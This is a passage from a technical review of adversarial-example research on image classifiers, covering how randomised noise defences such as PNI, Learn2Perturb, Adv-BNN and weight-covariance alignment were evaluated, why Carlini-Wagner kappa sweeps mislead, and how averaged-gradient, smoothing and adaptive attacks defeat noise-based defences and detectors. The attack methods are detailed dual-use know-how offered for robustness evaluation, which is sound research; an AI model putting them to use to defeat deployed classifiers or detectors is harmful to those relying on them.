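Jeddi and colleagues wrote their software in PyTorch and don't describe how their version of the attack records a success, so we can only assume that it works like Carlini's code. If it does, that would explain why an attack that always defeats an adversarially trained network barely affects a noisy one, and why a modest increase in $\kappa$ changes the result so much.

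Basic PGD avoids this selection because it returns the last image instead of the best one it found. Liu and colleagues argue that both PGD and Carlini-Wagner handle random weights automatically if they draw new weights at each step, because the noise averages out over many steps. This is true of the direction in which the image moves, but the Carlini-Wagner attack still chooses which image to keep based on a single draw, however many steps came before it.

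### Missing distances

Neither the Learn2Perturb paper nor its supplement reports how far the Carlini-Wagner attack had to change the images, or mentions an upper limit on that distance. The zeros in the accuracy table's column for adversarial training suggest that there was no limit, or a very generous one. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained in the manner of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy when the $L_2$ distance could not exceed 0.5.

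If the distance really was unlimited, any accuracy above zero is one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. All three defences have accuracy above zero at $\kappa=0$, and Learn2Perturb's is still clearly above zero at $\kappa=5$. Yet Jeddi and colleagues state that Learn2Perturb passes all five checks and that none of the three defences has obfuscated gradients.

A defence can pass the checks and still make the Carlini-Wagner attack fail if the checks used PGD. The accuracy of all three defences fell as the PGD budget grew, as the checks require. The five signs were designed to find faulty gradients, but the Carlini-Wagner attack fails for a different reason. In principle, this attack can also move the image as far as necessary, because its search can raise $c$ to $10^{10}$, where the distance hardly affects the objective. But if the attack succeeds by chance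 at a small $c$, it records a success and stops searching at larger distances.

The missing distances also weaken the case against the defences. A higher $\kappa$ usually requires a larger change to the image, so part of Learn2Perturb's decline from 83.6% to 34.8% may come from larger perturbations. If the examples at $\kappa=5$ were three or four times as far from the originals as those at $\kappa=0$, they would be weak evidence about robustness to small perturbations. The PGD test with 80 draws allowed an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7 at most, and all three defences kept around 50% accuracy within that limit. The $\kappa$ sweep therefore discredits the accuracies at $\kappa=0$ but does not establish the robust accuracy at any particular distance.

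In their own test of PNI, Rakin and colleagues had omitted the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported only the average $L_2$ distance it needed. They reasoned that the attack "should reach 100 % success rate against any defense".

| Network | No defence | Adversarial training | With PNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 0.12 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 2.39 | 2.63 |

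PNI made no difference on the first network and raised the distance by 10% on the second, but even that gain is doubtful. At the same setting, $\kappa=0$, Jeddi and colleagues found that PNI still classified 66.9% of attacked images correctly. If the same was true here, most of the examples behind the average distance would fail if the noise were drawn again.

The settings are also hard to reconcile with the distances. Rakin and colleagues report ten Adam steps of size 0.0005 per round of the search. Ten steps can change each pixel value by only about 0.005, so the $L_2$ distance over a whole CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.28. If each round starts again from the original image, as in Carlini's code, the attack couldn't have reached 1.97. Their version may have started each round from the previous round's result, or the description may be incomplete.

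### Kappa depends on the scale of the logits

Because $\kappa$ is a difference between logits, its strength depends on how large a network's logits are. Suppose a designer multiplies all the logits of a network by a positive constant $a$. The label stays the same for every image and every draw, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the margin $m(x')$ becomes $a\,m(x')$, and the attack now minimises

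$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(-a\,m(x'),-\kappa\big)=\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,a\,\max\big(-m(x'),-\tfrac{\kappa}{a}\big).$$

The search over $c$ absorbs the extra factor $a$. What remains is the attack on the original network with $\kappa/a$ in place of $\kappa$.

In the Learn2Perturb experiment, multiplying the network's logits by 2.5 would make the test at $\kappa=5$ equivalent to the test at $\kappa=2$ on the original network. The reported accuracy at $\kappa=5$ would rise from 34.8% to 66.5%, although the network's predicted classes would stay the same. Multiplying the logits by five would raise it to 76.4%. This could happen unintentionally, because training methods differ in the size of the logits they produce, as defensive distillation showed.

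Comparing defences within a row of the accuracy table is therefore not fair. Adv-BNN at $\kappa=5$ and PNI at $\kappa=2$ both have 16.0% accuracy. If Adv-BNN's logits were 2.5 times as large as PNI's, these tests would be equally demanding and the two defences would have done equally well, yet Adv-BNN seems far ahead in the $\kappa=5$ row. Only the $\kappa=0$ row is unaffected by scale, because zero divided by any scale factor is still zero. Learn2Perturb leads that row too, so scale can't fully explain its lead, but the selection of lucky draws distorts the results most in that row.

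Scaling the logits also scales the noise in them. In the stylised example, the effect of $\kappa$ depends on its size relative to the standard deviation of the margin. An evaluator can measure that standard deviation by classifying the same image many times, then choose values of $\kappa$ as multiples of it. This makes the comparison between two networks fairer, though the distances still have to be compared.

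### Repairing the attack

The most direct fix is to average the Carlini-Wagner loss over $n$ draws at each step, which is EOT applied to this attack, and to use the averaged margin for the acceptance test as well. Averaging reduces the noise in the margin by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the highest of 1,000 averages is only $3.2/\sqrt n$ single-draw standard deviations too high. The next table gives the resulting success rate on one fresh draw in the stylised example, with a noise of 1 logit.

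| $\kappa$ | Accepted on one draw | On an average of 10 | On an average of 100 | On the exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 15% | 37% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 49% | 75% | 84% |
| 2 | 11% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With $\kappa$ at zero, even an exact average gives a success rate of only 50%. With one draw per test, a $\kappa$ of 2 gives 11%. Using 100 draws with a $\kappa$ of 2 gives 95%, nearly the same as a $\kappa$ of 5 with one draw. The averaged attack uses a smaller margin, so it should usually need less distortion, which makes it the better test of a defence meant to resist small changes. Its drawback is that every step needs $n$ gradients instead of one.

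Averaging the loss would make the gradients more accurate, but unless the acceptance test also changed, the attack would still store whichever image had passed by chance on a single draw of the noise.

A repair that needs less computation keeps the optimiser unchanged and changes only the acceptance test. When an image passes on the current draw and is closer to the original than the best so far, the attack classifies it on a set of fresh draws and stores it only if it fools the network on most of them. This adds forward passes only for the few images that get that far, and needs no extra gradients. The same result should decide whether the search lowers $c$, because otherwise lucky successes would still push later rounds towards the original image.

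If the new test uses only a few draws, it can also accept images that pass by luck. An image that fools the defence half the time has about a 1% chance of fooling it on at least nine draws out of ten, so about 11 of 1,000 such images would pass. Requiring 90 successes out of 100 makes it practically impossible for such an image to pass. In either case, the evaluator should measure the final success rate on draws not used to accept the image, as in Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure.

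The evaluator should report the distance at each $\kappa$ along with the accuracy. For every image, the attack can keep the closest successful example found at any $\kappa$, as Cao and Gong did in their search. This gives a curve of accuracy against distance, in which $\kappa$ no longer appears and the scale of the logits has little influence.

### Random Spiking and held-out models

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) came to similar conclusions about testing in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, though the randomness they studied is mainly in training. Random Spiking replaces the outputs of some randomly chosen units near the input with random numbers drawn uniformly from the range of values in that layer. The network learns to classify despite this noise. At test time, the system can either switch the noise off or average the output over several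 noisy passes.

The attacker in their main test knows the defence and the training process but not the final weights, and so relies on transfer from substitute networks trained by the same method. Ge and colleagues objected that evaluators usually build each example on a single substitute, which underestimates a determined attacker. Their own attack has three stages:

1. Run the Carlini-Wagner attack on eight substitute networks at once, using the sum of their losses.
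2. Test each example on seven other networks that the attack has not used, and discard it unless it fools at least five.
3. Test the remaining examples on one further network, which stands for the real target.

They trained 16 networks for each of nine training schemes and used each of the eight networks outside the first stage in turn as the target. At the same distance from the original image, examples built on eight networks transferred considerably more often than those built on one. Those that passed the second stage transferred even more often.

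Fooling eight networks at once requires a larger perturbation. At $\kappa=0$ on CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ distance rose as follows.

| Training | One network | Eight networks | Error on unattacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.17 | 0.25 | 4.4% |
| Random Spiking | 0.32 | 0.49 | 5.6% |
| Random Spiking with adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.64 | 6.2% |

Random Spiking with adversarial training did best of the nine schemes, both on these distances and in the transfer tests. Ge and colleagues were assessing their own defence, but they tested it with the same stronger attack as the others. The white-box distances in the table come only from attacks at $\kappa=0$, so for any scheme that also uses noise when it classifies, they have the same weakness as the distances reported for PNI.

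For the transfer tests, Ge and colleagues varied $\kappa$ but argued against comparing defences at equal $\kappa$. Instead, they grouped the examples by $L_2$ distance and compared how often each group transferred. On MNIST, they used values of $\kappa$ up to 15 with a maximum distance of 3.0, while on CIFAR-10 a $\kappa$ as high as 100 still produced examples within a distance of 1.0. A value of $\kappa$ therefore means little on its own, and a sweep that ends at 5, as in the Learn2Perturb experiment, may cover most of the useful range on one network and very little of it on another.

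Discarding weak examples turns the success rate into the share of remaining examples that fool the target. This share can be high even if only a few images have a remaining example. It is the right measure for an attacker who needs a few reliable examples and can choose among many images. To estimate robust accuracy, an evaluator would have to count every image without a remaining example as a failed attack.

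The same procedure suits a defence with noise at test time and takes far less computation there, because the attacker can get a new held-out model by drawing new random numbers instead of training another network. The attacker could optimise on eight draws, check the candidates on 100 others and still leave the evaluator as many unused draws as the final measurement needs.

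## Learned noise tested again with stronger attacks

The $\kappa$ sweep cast doubt on the learned-noise defences' scores under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but their scores under PGD still looked sound. Even when Jeddi and colleagues averaged the gradient over 80 draws at each step, the three defences scored about five to nine points higher than adversarial training without noise had under ordinary PGD. The noise therefore appeared to add real robustness.

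However, Jeddi and colleagues' standard PGD attack takes only seven steps. When other researchers ran longer attacks, compared noisy networks with noise-free ones and smoothed the loss surface, most of the apparent benefit disappeared.

### Averaged gradients against Adv-BNN

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, had already obtained a less favourable result for Adv-BNN, one of the three. He tested it on STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with 150 steps of PGD. One version of the attack drew new weights at each step and used a single gradient, as Liu and colleagues had proposed. The other averaged the gradient over several draws of the weights. The defence averaged 40 passes for each prediction.

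Zimmermann also adversarially trained a network without noise, using better settings than those of the original baseline. He trained an Adv-BNN as well, on examples built with averaged gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two $L_\infty$ budgets.

| Network | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
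| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

Averaging removes Adv-BNN's seven-point lead at the smaller budget and turns its ten-point lead at the larger one into a two-point deficit. Running the attack for more than 150 steps made no difference. Liu and colleagues had argued that noise in single-draw gradients averages out over many steps, but here it evidently didn't average out enough. Large steps could explain this, but the comment doesn't give the step size.

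The last row suggests that noisy gradients also weaken adversarial training. Retraining Adv-BNN on examples from the stronger attack lowered its accuracy without an attack by almost seven points, to about the level of the noise-free network, and raised its accuracy at the larger budget from 8.6% to 13.4%. The original Adv-BNN had probably learned from weaker examples, so it lost less ordinary accuracy and gained less robustness. The retrained version still beats the noise-free network by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but Zimmermann cautions that the choice of training settings could explain such a small lead. His evidence covers only STL-10 because faults in the published code deterred him from testing the other datasets.

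### The same network without noise

Rakin and colleagues had reported that PNI showed none of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues used PNI to test whether the absence of these signs is enough to rule out obfuscated gradients. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with and without PNI on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, then attacked both models with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, using either one draw per step or an average of 25. They repeated the comparison on DeiT-S, a vision transformer, with all 1,000 classes and five draws per step instead of 25. The results below are for a budget of 4/255.

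| Network | No attack | PGD, one draw | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| ResNet-50, PNI with one noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| ResNet-50, PNI with one noise level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.04% | 27.24% | – |
| DeiT-S, PNI with one noise level per layer | 68.77% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Standard PNI appears to add almost ten points to the ResNet-50's accuracy when the attack draws noise once per step, but with EOT the noisy network scores six points less than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested five versions of PNI on ResNet-50 and three on DeiT-S, each at two budgets. In all 16 cases, PGD with EOT left the noisy network less accurate than the noise-free one.

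These results would be hard to interpret without the noise-free network, because a noisy network's accuracy under attack depends on how much adversarial training protects it, how much the noise protects it and how much the noise hampers the attack. The drop from 60.60% to 44.50% shows that the noise hampered the attack, but not whether the noise contributes to the remaining 44.50%. Comparing PNI with an undefended network wouldn't settle this either, because the difference would include the effect of adversarial training. The right control has the same architecture, data and adversarial training, but no noise. If the noisy network does no better than this control under the best available attack on each, there is no evidence that the noise helps.

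The control has to be a network trained without noise from the start. Switching the noise off in a network trained with it is a different experiment, because the weights have adapted to the noise.

The comparison doesn't prove that PNI makes a network less robust. Both accuracies are upper bounds, and a longer attack might lower the noise-free network's accuracy too. Popovic and colleagues also kept the strongest of five restarts. If they counted an image as misclassified whenever one restart succeeded on a single noise draw, the noisy network had five chances to misclassify it because of an unlucky draw. This would exaggerate the noisy network's disadvantage, but it can't explain why PNI looked better without EOT, since those attacks also had five restarts.

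The claim that PNI passes the checklist comes from Rakin and colleagues' own tests, which Popovic and colleagues didn't repeat on ImageNet. Popovic and colleagues did find that ten-step PGD was more effective than one-step FGSM on ImageNet, which rules out one of the checklist's signs of obfuscated gradients. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that even with EOT it may miss some obfuscated gradients.

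### Weight-covariance alignment

PNI and Learn2Perturb draw the noise for each weight or activation independently. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, let the noise in different activations be correlated, and placed it just before the network's last layer:

$$h(x)=W\big(f(x)+z\big)+b,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma).$$

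Here $f$ is everything before the last layer, $W$ and $b$ are that layer's weights and offsets, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which the network learns.

The design follows from a bound for two classes. With a single weight vector $w$, the noise adds a normal random number with variance $w^\top\Sigma w$ to the score. Suppose an attack can move the noise-free score by at most $\Delta$. The chance of an error then rises by at most $\Delta$ times the highest point of the normal density, so

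$$\text{increase in error probability}\le\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

Training therefore penalises large weights and rewards a large $w^\top\Sigma w$ for each class, which aligns the noise with the weights. It uses only unattacked images, so it needs much less computation than adversarial training.

The bound limits only the increase in errors under attack, so enormous noise would satisfy it by making the classifier guess even without an attack. $\Delta$ can also be very large for a deep network. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked the bound on linear classifiers that separate handwritten zeros from ones, for which they could calculate $\Delta$.

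On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 had 93.2% accuracy without an attack and 71.4% under ten steps of PGD with 50 draws per step, at a budget of 8/255. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy fell from 89.4% at $\kappa=0.1$ to 55.0% at $\kappa=5$. They concluded that the defence passes all five checks, but their results contradict this. The next table compares PGD with 100 restarts to the Square attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients.

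| Budget, in brightness levels out of 255 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 73.2% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 28.2% | 10.5% |
| Accuracy under Square | 51.7% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% | 28.6% |

At the standard budget of eight levels, the attack without gradients beats PGD by 22 points. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is one of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Eustratiadis and colleagues ruled out this sign by comparing PGD with black-box attacks that change between one and five pixels, which have a different kind of budget. Accuracy under PGD also falls by only 3.5 points when the budget grows from one level to 16, much less than it normally should.

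Because of where the noise is added, it shifts the logits by $Wz$ whatever the image, so the difference between two logits has the same gradient with respect to the image on every draw. An attacker could therefore use a simpler attack: switch the noise off, use exact gradients to push the margin far beyond zero, and then test the result with the noise on. With two classes, the label without noise is also the most common label with noise, so an attack that changes the first also changes the second. The paper's control experiments don't include this attack. They used cross-entropy, whose gradient depends on the noise because it weights the classes by their noisy probabilities.

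### Smoothing over nearby inputs

Two years later, the same group attacked its own defence and several others. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) argue that a loss surface can remain rugged even after an attacker averages over the noise. The gradient at a point may then be exact but useless, because it describes a tiny bump rather than the overall slope.

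A one-pixel example shows the problem. Suppose the loss is

$$L(x)=x+0.01\sin(x/0.002).$$

It rises with an overall slope of 1, but the ripple makes the local slope vary between $-4$ and 6. At 44% of points the slope is negative, so PGD would move the pixel the wrong way. The remedy is to average the loss over nearby inputs:

$$\tilde L(x)=\mathbb E_\eta\big[L(x+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

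Mathematicians call this the Weierstrass transform. With $\sigma=0.004$, it shrinks the ripple to 14% of its original size. The slope then stays between about 0.3 and 1.7, so every step goes in the right direction.

EOT averages over different networks at the same input, while the Weierstrass transform averages over different inputs. EOT does not remove ripple that is the same in every draw of the defence. On a deterministic network EOT has no effect, but smoothing over inputs still works.

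Eustratiadis and colleagues combine both methods with PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats these steps:

1. Add normal noise to the current image to create $m$ nearby images.
2. Compute the gradient for each nearby image on $n$ draws of the defence, or once if the defence is deterministic.
3. Average all $mn$ gradients.
4. Move each pixel by 0.01 in the direction given by the sign of the average.
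5. Return the image to the permitted budget.

They set $m$ and $n$ to 16, so each step against a randomised defence takes 256 gradients and 100 steps take 25,600. They chose $\sigma=0.05$ for normalised images after trying a range of values. A much smaller $\sigma$ puts the samples too close together to smooth anything, and a much larger one puts them too far from the current image to indicate the slope there.

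### More steps or more smoothing

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The last two defences are deterministic. *k*-winners-take-all replaces the usual activation function with a discontinuous one, and Anti-Adversaries puts an extra layer in front of an already trained network.

| Defence | 10 steps | 10 steps, smoothed | 100 steps | 100 steps, smoothed |
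|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| *k*-winners-take-all | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| Anti-Adversaries | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |

For Learn2Perturb, going from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 35.6 points, and smoothing the longer attack lowered it by only another 2.3. The 80-draw test in the Learn2Perturb paper therefore probably stopped too early. For PNI, the extra steps and the smoothing each lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Weight-covariance alignment lost only 3.1 points to the extra steps alone and 8.4 to smoothing alone, but 24.1 to both together.

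In the first column, the figures for PNI and Learn2Perturb are the same as those Jeddi and colleagues published for seven steps. They may therefore come from different networks than the 100-step figures, although Eustratiadis and colleagues write that they retrained every randomised network. A separate experiment with ten steps and 16 draws gave similar accuracies, 49.1% for PNI and 54.4% for Learn2Perturb, so a difference between networks is unlikely to explain the large drops at 100 steps.

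That experiment also compared averaging gradients over draws of the noise with smoothing, which averages them over nearby images. Against PNI, 16 draws at one image left 49.1% accuracy, 16 nearby images left 48.7%, and both together left 34.8%. Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two methods solve different problems. However, the combined attack used 256 gradients per step, while each method alone used 16. Raising either method alone to 32 samples didn't match the combination, but a fair test would have averaged 256 draws without smoothing. If each nearby image also had its own draw of the noise, smoothing alone was already averaging over 16 draws, which would explain why the first two results are so close.

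The deterministic defences give cleaner evidence that a rugged loss surface can hamper attacks on its own. They have no noise to average out, so recomputing the gradient at the same image would change nothing, yet smoothing still lowered their accuracy by 17 to 25 points. It also strengthened ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, by 6 to 15 points across the CIFAR-10 tests.

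These results lack the control that Popovic and colleagues used, an adversarially trained network without noise. The tables also omit the retrained networks' accuracy on unattacked images. Jeddi and colleagues' noise-free ResNet-18 had 43.9% accuracy after seven attack steps. If it lost only a few more points in a longer attack, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did between seven and 20 steps, PNI and Learn2Perturb would be much less robust than the same network without noise. That deficit would be larger than the one Popovic and colleagues found for PNI, and someone should repeat the test with the control before relying on this estimate.

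### Tests and proposals since 2023

Nobody appears to have published another direct test of PNI, Learn2Perturb or weight-covariance alignment since then. The closest work is *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), which examined Bayesian neural networks without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 40 steps of PGD with ten draws per step reduced the accuracy of three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 to between 4.2% and 5.3%. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 4.7%, so random weights alone gave no meaningful protection.

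Feng and colleagues traced several earlier claims of robustness to programming errors. In one case, the attack code applied the softmax function twice, and very large logits reduced many gradients to zero. Earlier researchers had reported 97.0% accuracy under PGD for a Bayesian network on MNIST, but the corrected attack lowered this to 2.2%.

They also advise attackers to compute the loss of the averaged prediction, not the average of the losses. Suppose there are two classes and the defence averages two draws. One perturbation gives the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, and another gives it 0.4 on both draws. The average cross-entropy loss is 1.96 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so an attack that maximises the average loss would choose the first. But the defence still classifies the first correctly, with an averaged probability of 0.505, and misclassifies the second, with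 0.4. Zimmermann averaged the gradients of individual losses, although Adv-BNN averages probabilities, so an attack using the loss of the averaged prediction might lower his accuracies further.

Noise doesn't always hamper an attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against a defence with noise in its internal features. Accuracy also held steady with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, and gradient attacks did better than the gradient-free Square attack. These results suggest that the gradients were reliable, but only a noise-free control could show how much the noise contributed to robustness.

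*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a different randomised defence that was much harder to attack directly, because it masked its gradients and the attack had trouble converging. The attackers removed the component that combines the internal predictions and used EOT to build examples on the simpler network. These examples reduced the full defence's accuracy to about 20–30%. An attack on weight-covariance alignment with the noise switched off would follow the same approach.

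*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) returns to correlated noise as a defence, with a covariance based on how activations change between clean and altered inputs. This noise did better than unstructured noise against a wide range of attacks. The paper leaves open whether the unusual results under the Square attack are an outlier or a sign that black-box attacks behave differently from white-box ones. The question deserves more testing, given the Square results for weight-covariance alignment.

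Some recent evaluations are also more cautious. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports results for its defence against PGD with up to 100 steps, Square, transfer attacks and a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. The defence had 86.81% accuracy without an attack and 81.81% under Square, but the paper warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the defence's robust accuracy.

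### What the noise may still contribute

Weight-covariance alignment kept 37.6% accuracy under the strongest attack in the 2022 tests. This is only an upper bound on its robustness, but it is substantial for a method without adversarial training. In Eustratiadis and colleagues' original experiments, an undefended ResNet-18 had only 3.9% accuracy after ten steps of PGD. Training the network and the noise together mattered. When the group added learned noise to a network that was already trained, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 41.6%, compared with 71.4% for joint training.

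Noise may therefore be more useful for regularising a network, which means discouraging it from fitting its training data too closely, than for confusing attackers. PNI raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked images by four points, although weaker adversarial training could also explain this. *A Novel Noise Injection-based Training Scheme for Better Model Robustness* (2023) reports that injecting noise during training improved accuracy on the original data and under several types of attack.

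If the benefit comes from training, it should survive when the noise is switched off. Rakin and colleagues' results are mixed. With its noise off, their 20-layer PNI network did worse than the same architecture trained without noise. Their 56-layer network, also with its noise off, had 41.6% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with the 40.1% that Jeddi and colleagues measured for the same architecture trained without noise. This gain of 1.5 points is small, but it can't come from noise interfering with the attack, because both networks were tested without noise.

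## Detectors that use random noise: why a larger kappa is not always a stronger attack

The noisy networks covered so far label every input, whereas a detector measures how a network's prediction responds to random noise and rejects inputs that respond unusually. The attacker therefore needs an input that the network mislabels and the detector accepts. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 5 lowered the accuracy of all three learned-noise defences. Against a detector, however, a higher $\kappa$ can weaken the attack, because a very confident prediction can itself lead the detector to reject the input.

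A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of unattacked inputs it rejects. The two rates must be read together because a detector that rejected inputs at random could have a high detection rate, but its false positive rate would be equally high.

### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie away from the training data, where a network should be unsure of its answer. To measure this, they left dropout on at test time and classified each input $T=50$ times. If $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities on draw $t$, the uncertainty is

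$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\|p_t\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T p_t\Big\|_2^2,$$

which is the variance of each class's probability over the draws, added up over the classes. It is zero if every draw gives the same probabilities. If half the draws are certain of one class and half are certain of another, it is 0.5.

Feinman and colleagues considered FGSM, an iterative version of it, JSMA and the $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, all designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. They combined the uncertainty with a measure of how close an input's internal features are to those of the training images. On MNIST, the combination scored an adversarial example as more suspicious than a legitimate image in 92.6% of random pairs. Across their datasets, the figure was 85–93%.

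In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the uncertainty measure alone, rejecting any input with $U$ above 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples, with a false positive rate below 1%. When their own $L_2$ attack took no account of the detector, the detector caught 75% of its examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. These examples were probably built with $\kappa=0$, because their average distance on MNIST, 2.05, matches the figure the paper gives elsewhere for low-confidence examples. Such examples lie near the decision boundary, where dropping a few units is often enough to change the label.

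A higher margin helps the attacker evade this detector. Suppose there are two classes and dropout gives the wrong class's lead a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit. $U$ is about 0.09 when the average lead is zero, 0.03 when it is 2 and 0.01 when it is 3. The last value is below the threshold, so an example with an average lead of 3 or more passes.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the detector failed. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class whose logit exceeds all the others exactly when $U$ is above the threshold, then ran their usual attack on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. As with cross-entropy, no single weight $c$ worked, because $U$ depends on probabilities rather than logits.

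They then dropped $U$ from the loss. Instead, they sampled $K$ dropout networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, kept them fixed, and minimised

$$\sum_{j=1}^K\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

together with the distance. If the target class $t$ wins on enough sampled networks, it will usually win on new ones too, and $U$ will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner don't state which $\kappa$ they used for it.

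The attack needed much more distortion than one on an undefended network. The average $L_2$ distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, enough for people to begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which people still don't notice. Carlini and Wagner compare this increase with transfer between CIFAR-10 networks, which takes about four times the usual distortion. Of the ten detectors they attacked, they considered this the only one not completely broken. The detection rates of 75% and 95% were therefore misleading, but the detector did make attacks harder.

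### Measuring how noise moves the logits

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add noise to the image and look at the logits instead of the label. Let $y$ be the class the network predicts for $x$, and let $m_i(x)=Z(x)_y-Z(x)_i$ be its lead over another class $i$. Their test is based on the average amount of this lead that noise removes:

$$D_i(x)=m_i(x)-\mathbb E_\eta\big[m_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

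The detector standardises $D_i$ using its typical values for each pair of classes, and rejects the input if the result exceeds a threshold for any $i$. The full version uses several kinds and strengths of noise, with 256 noisy copies for each, and takes a majority vote.

The test can work even when noise doesn't change the predicted label. Roth and colleagues found that noise moved the logits of adversarial examples towards the true class, but generally not far enough to restore the correct label. Because the detector can pick up these smaller shifts, it is more sensitive than a vote over noisy copies.

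Roth and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It caught 99.1% of PGD examples on a wide residual network, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%. It also caught 91.6% of examples from the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, with 4.8% false positives, but Roth and colleagues give no value of $\kappa$ for that test.

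They also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and averages the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies at each step. Detection fell to between 71.4% and 81.3% on three networks. In a separate measurement, PGD examples were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary in $L_2$ distance, compared with 0.27 for unattacked images, so they weren't simply too close to the boundary.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain these results by splitting the statistic into two parts:

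$$D_i(x)=\underbrace{-\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[m_i(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{m_i(x)}_{s_2}.$$

The first part, $s_1$, is large when noise often changes the label, and the second, $s_2$, is large when the network is unusually confident. A Carlini-Wagner example near the boundary has a large $s_1$ but a small $s_2$. PGD keeps increasing the loss, so it produces an abnormally large $s_2$. Averaging PGD over noisy copies reduces $s_1$ but does not limit $s_2$.

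Invented numbers show how an attack can fail with either a low or a high $\kappa$. Suppose noise reduces an unattacked image's lead from 10 to 9, so $D_i$ is 1, and the detector rejects any image with $D_i$ above 2. For an adversarial example with $\kappa=0$, noise might reduce the lead from 0 to $-3$, so $D_i$ is 3. For one with $\kappa=50$, it might reduce the lead from 50 to 44, so $D_i$ is 6. The detector rejects both, although noise never changes the second example's label.

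In the earlier model of margin against noise, $D_i$ corresponds to $b$, the average drop in the margin. A vote fails once $\kappa$ exceeds $b$, but this detector measures $b$ itself, so if $b$ stays the same as $\kappa$ rises, no value of $\kappa$ evades the detector.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, ran 50 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 using the Carlini-Wagner loss with a high value of $\kappa=50$ and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. The noise level is a standard deviation, with pixel values scaled from $-1$ to 1.

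| Noise level | $\kappa=50$ | $\kappa=50$, also averaged over noisy copies | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 77.6% | 0.0% |

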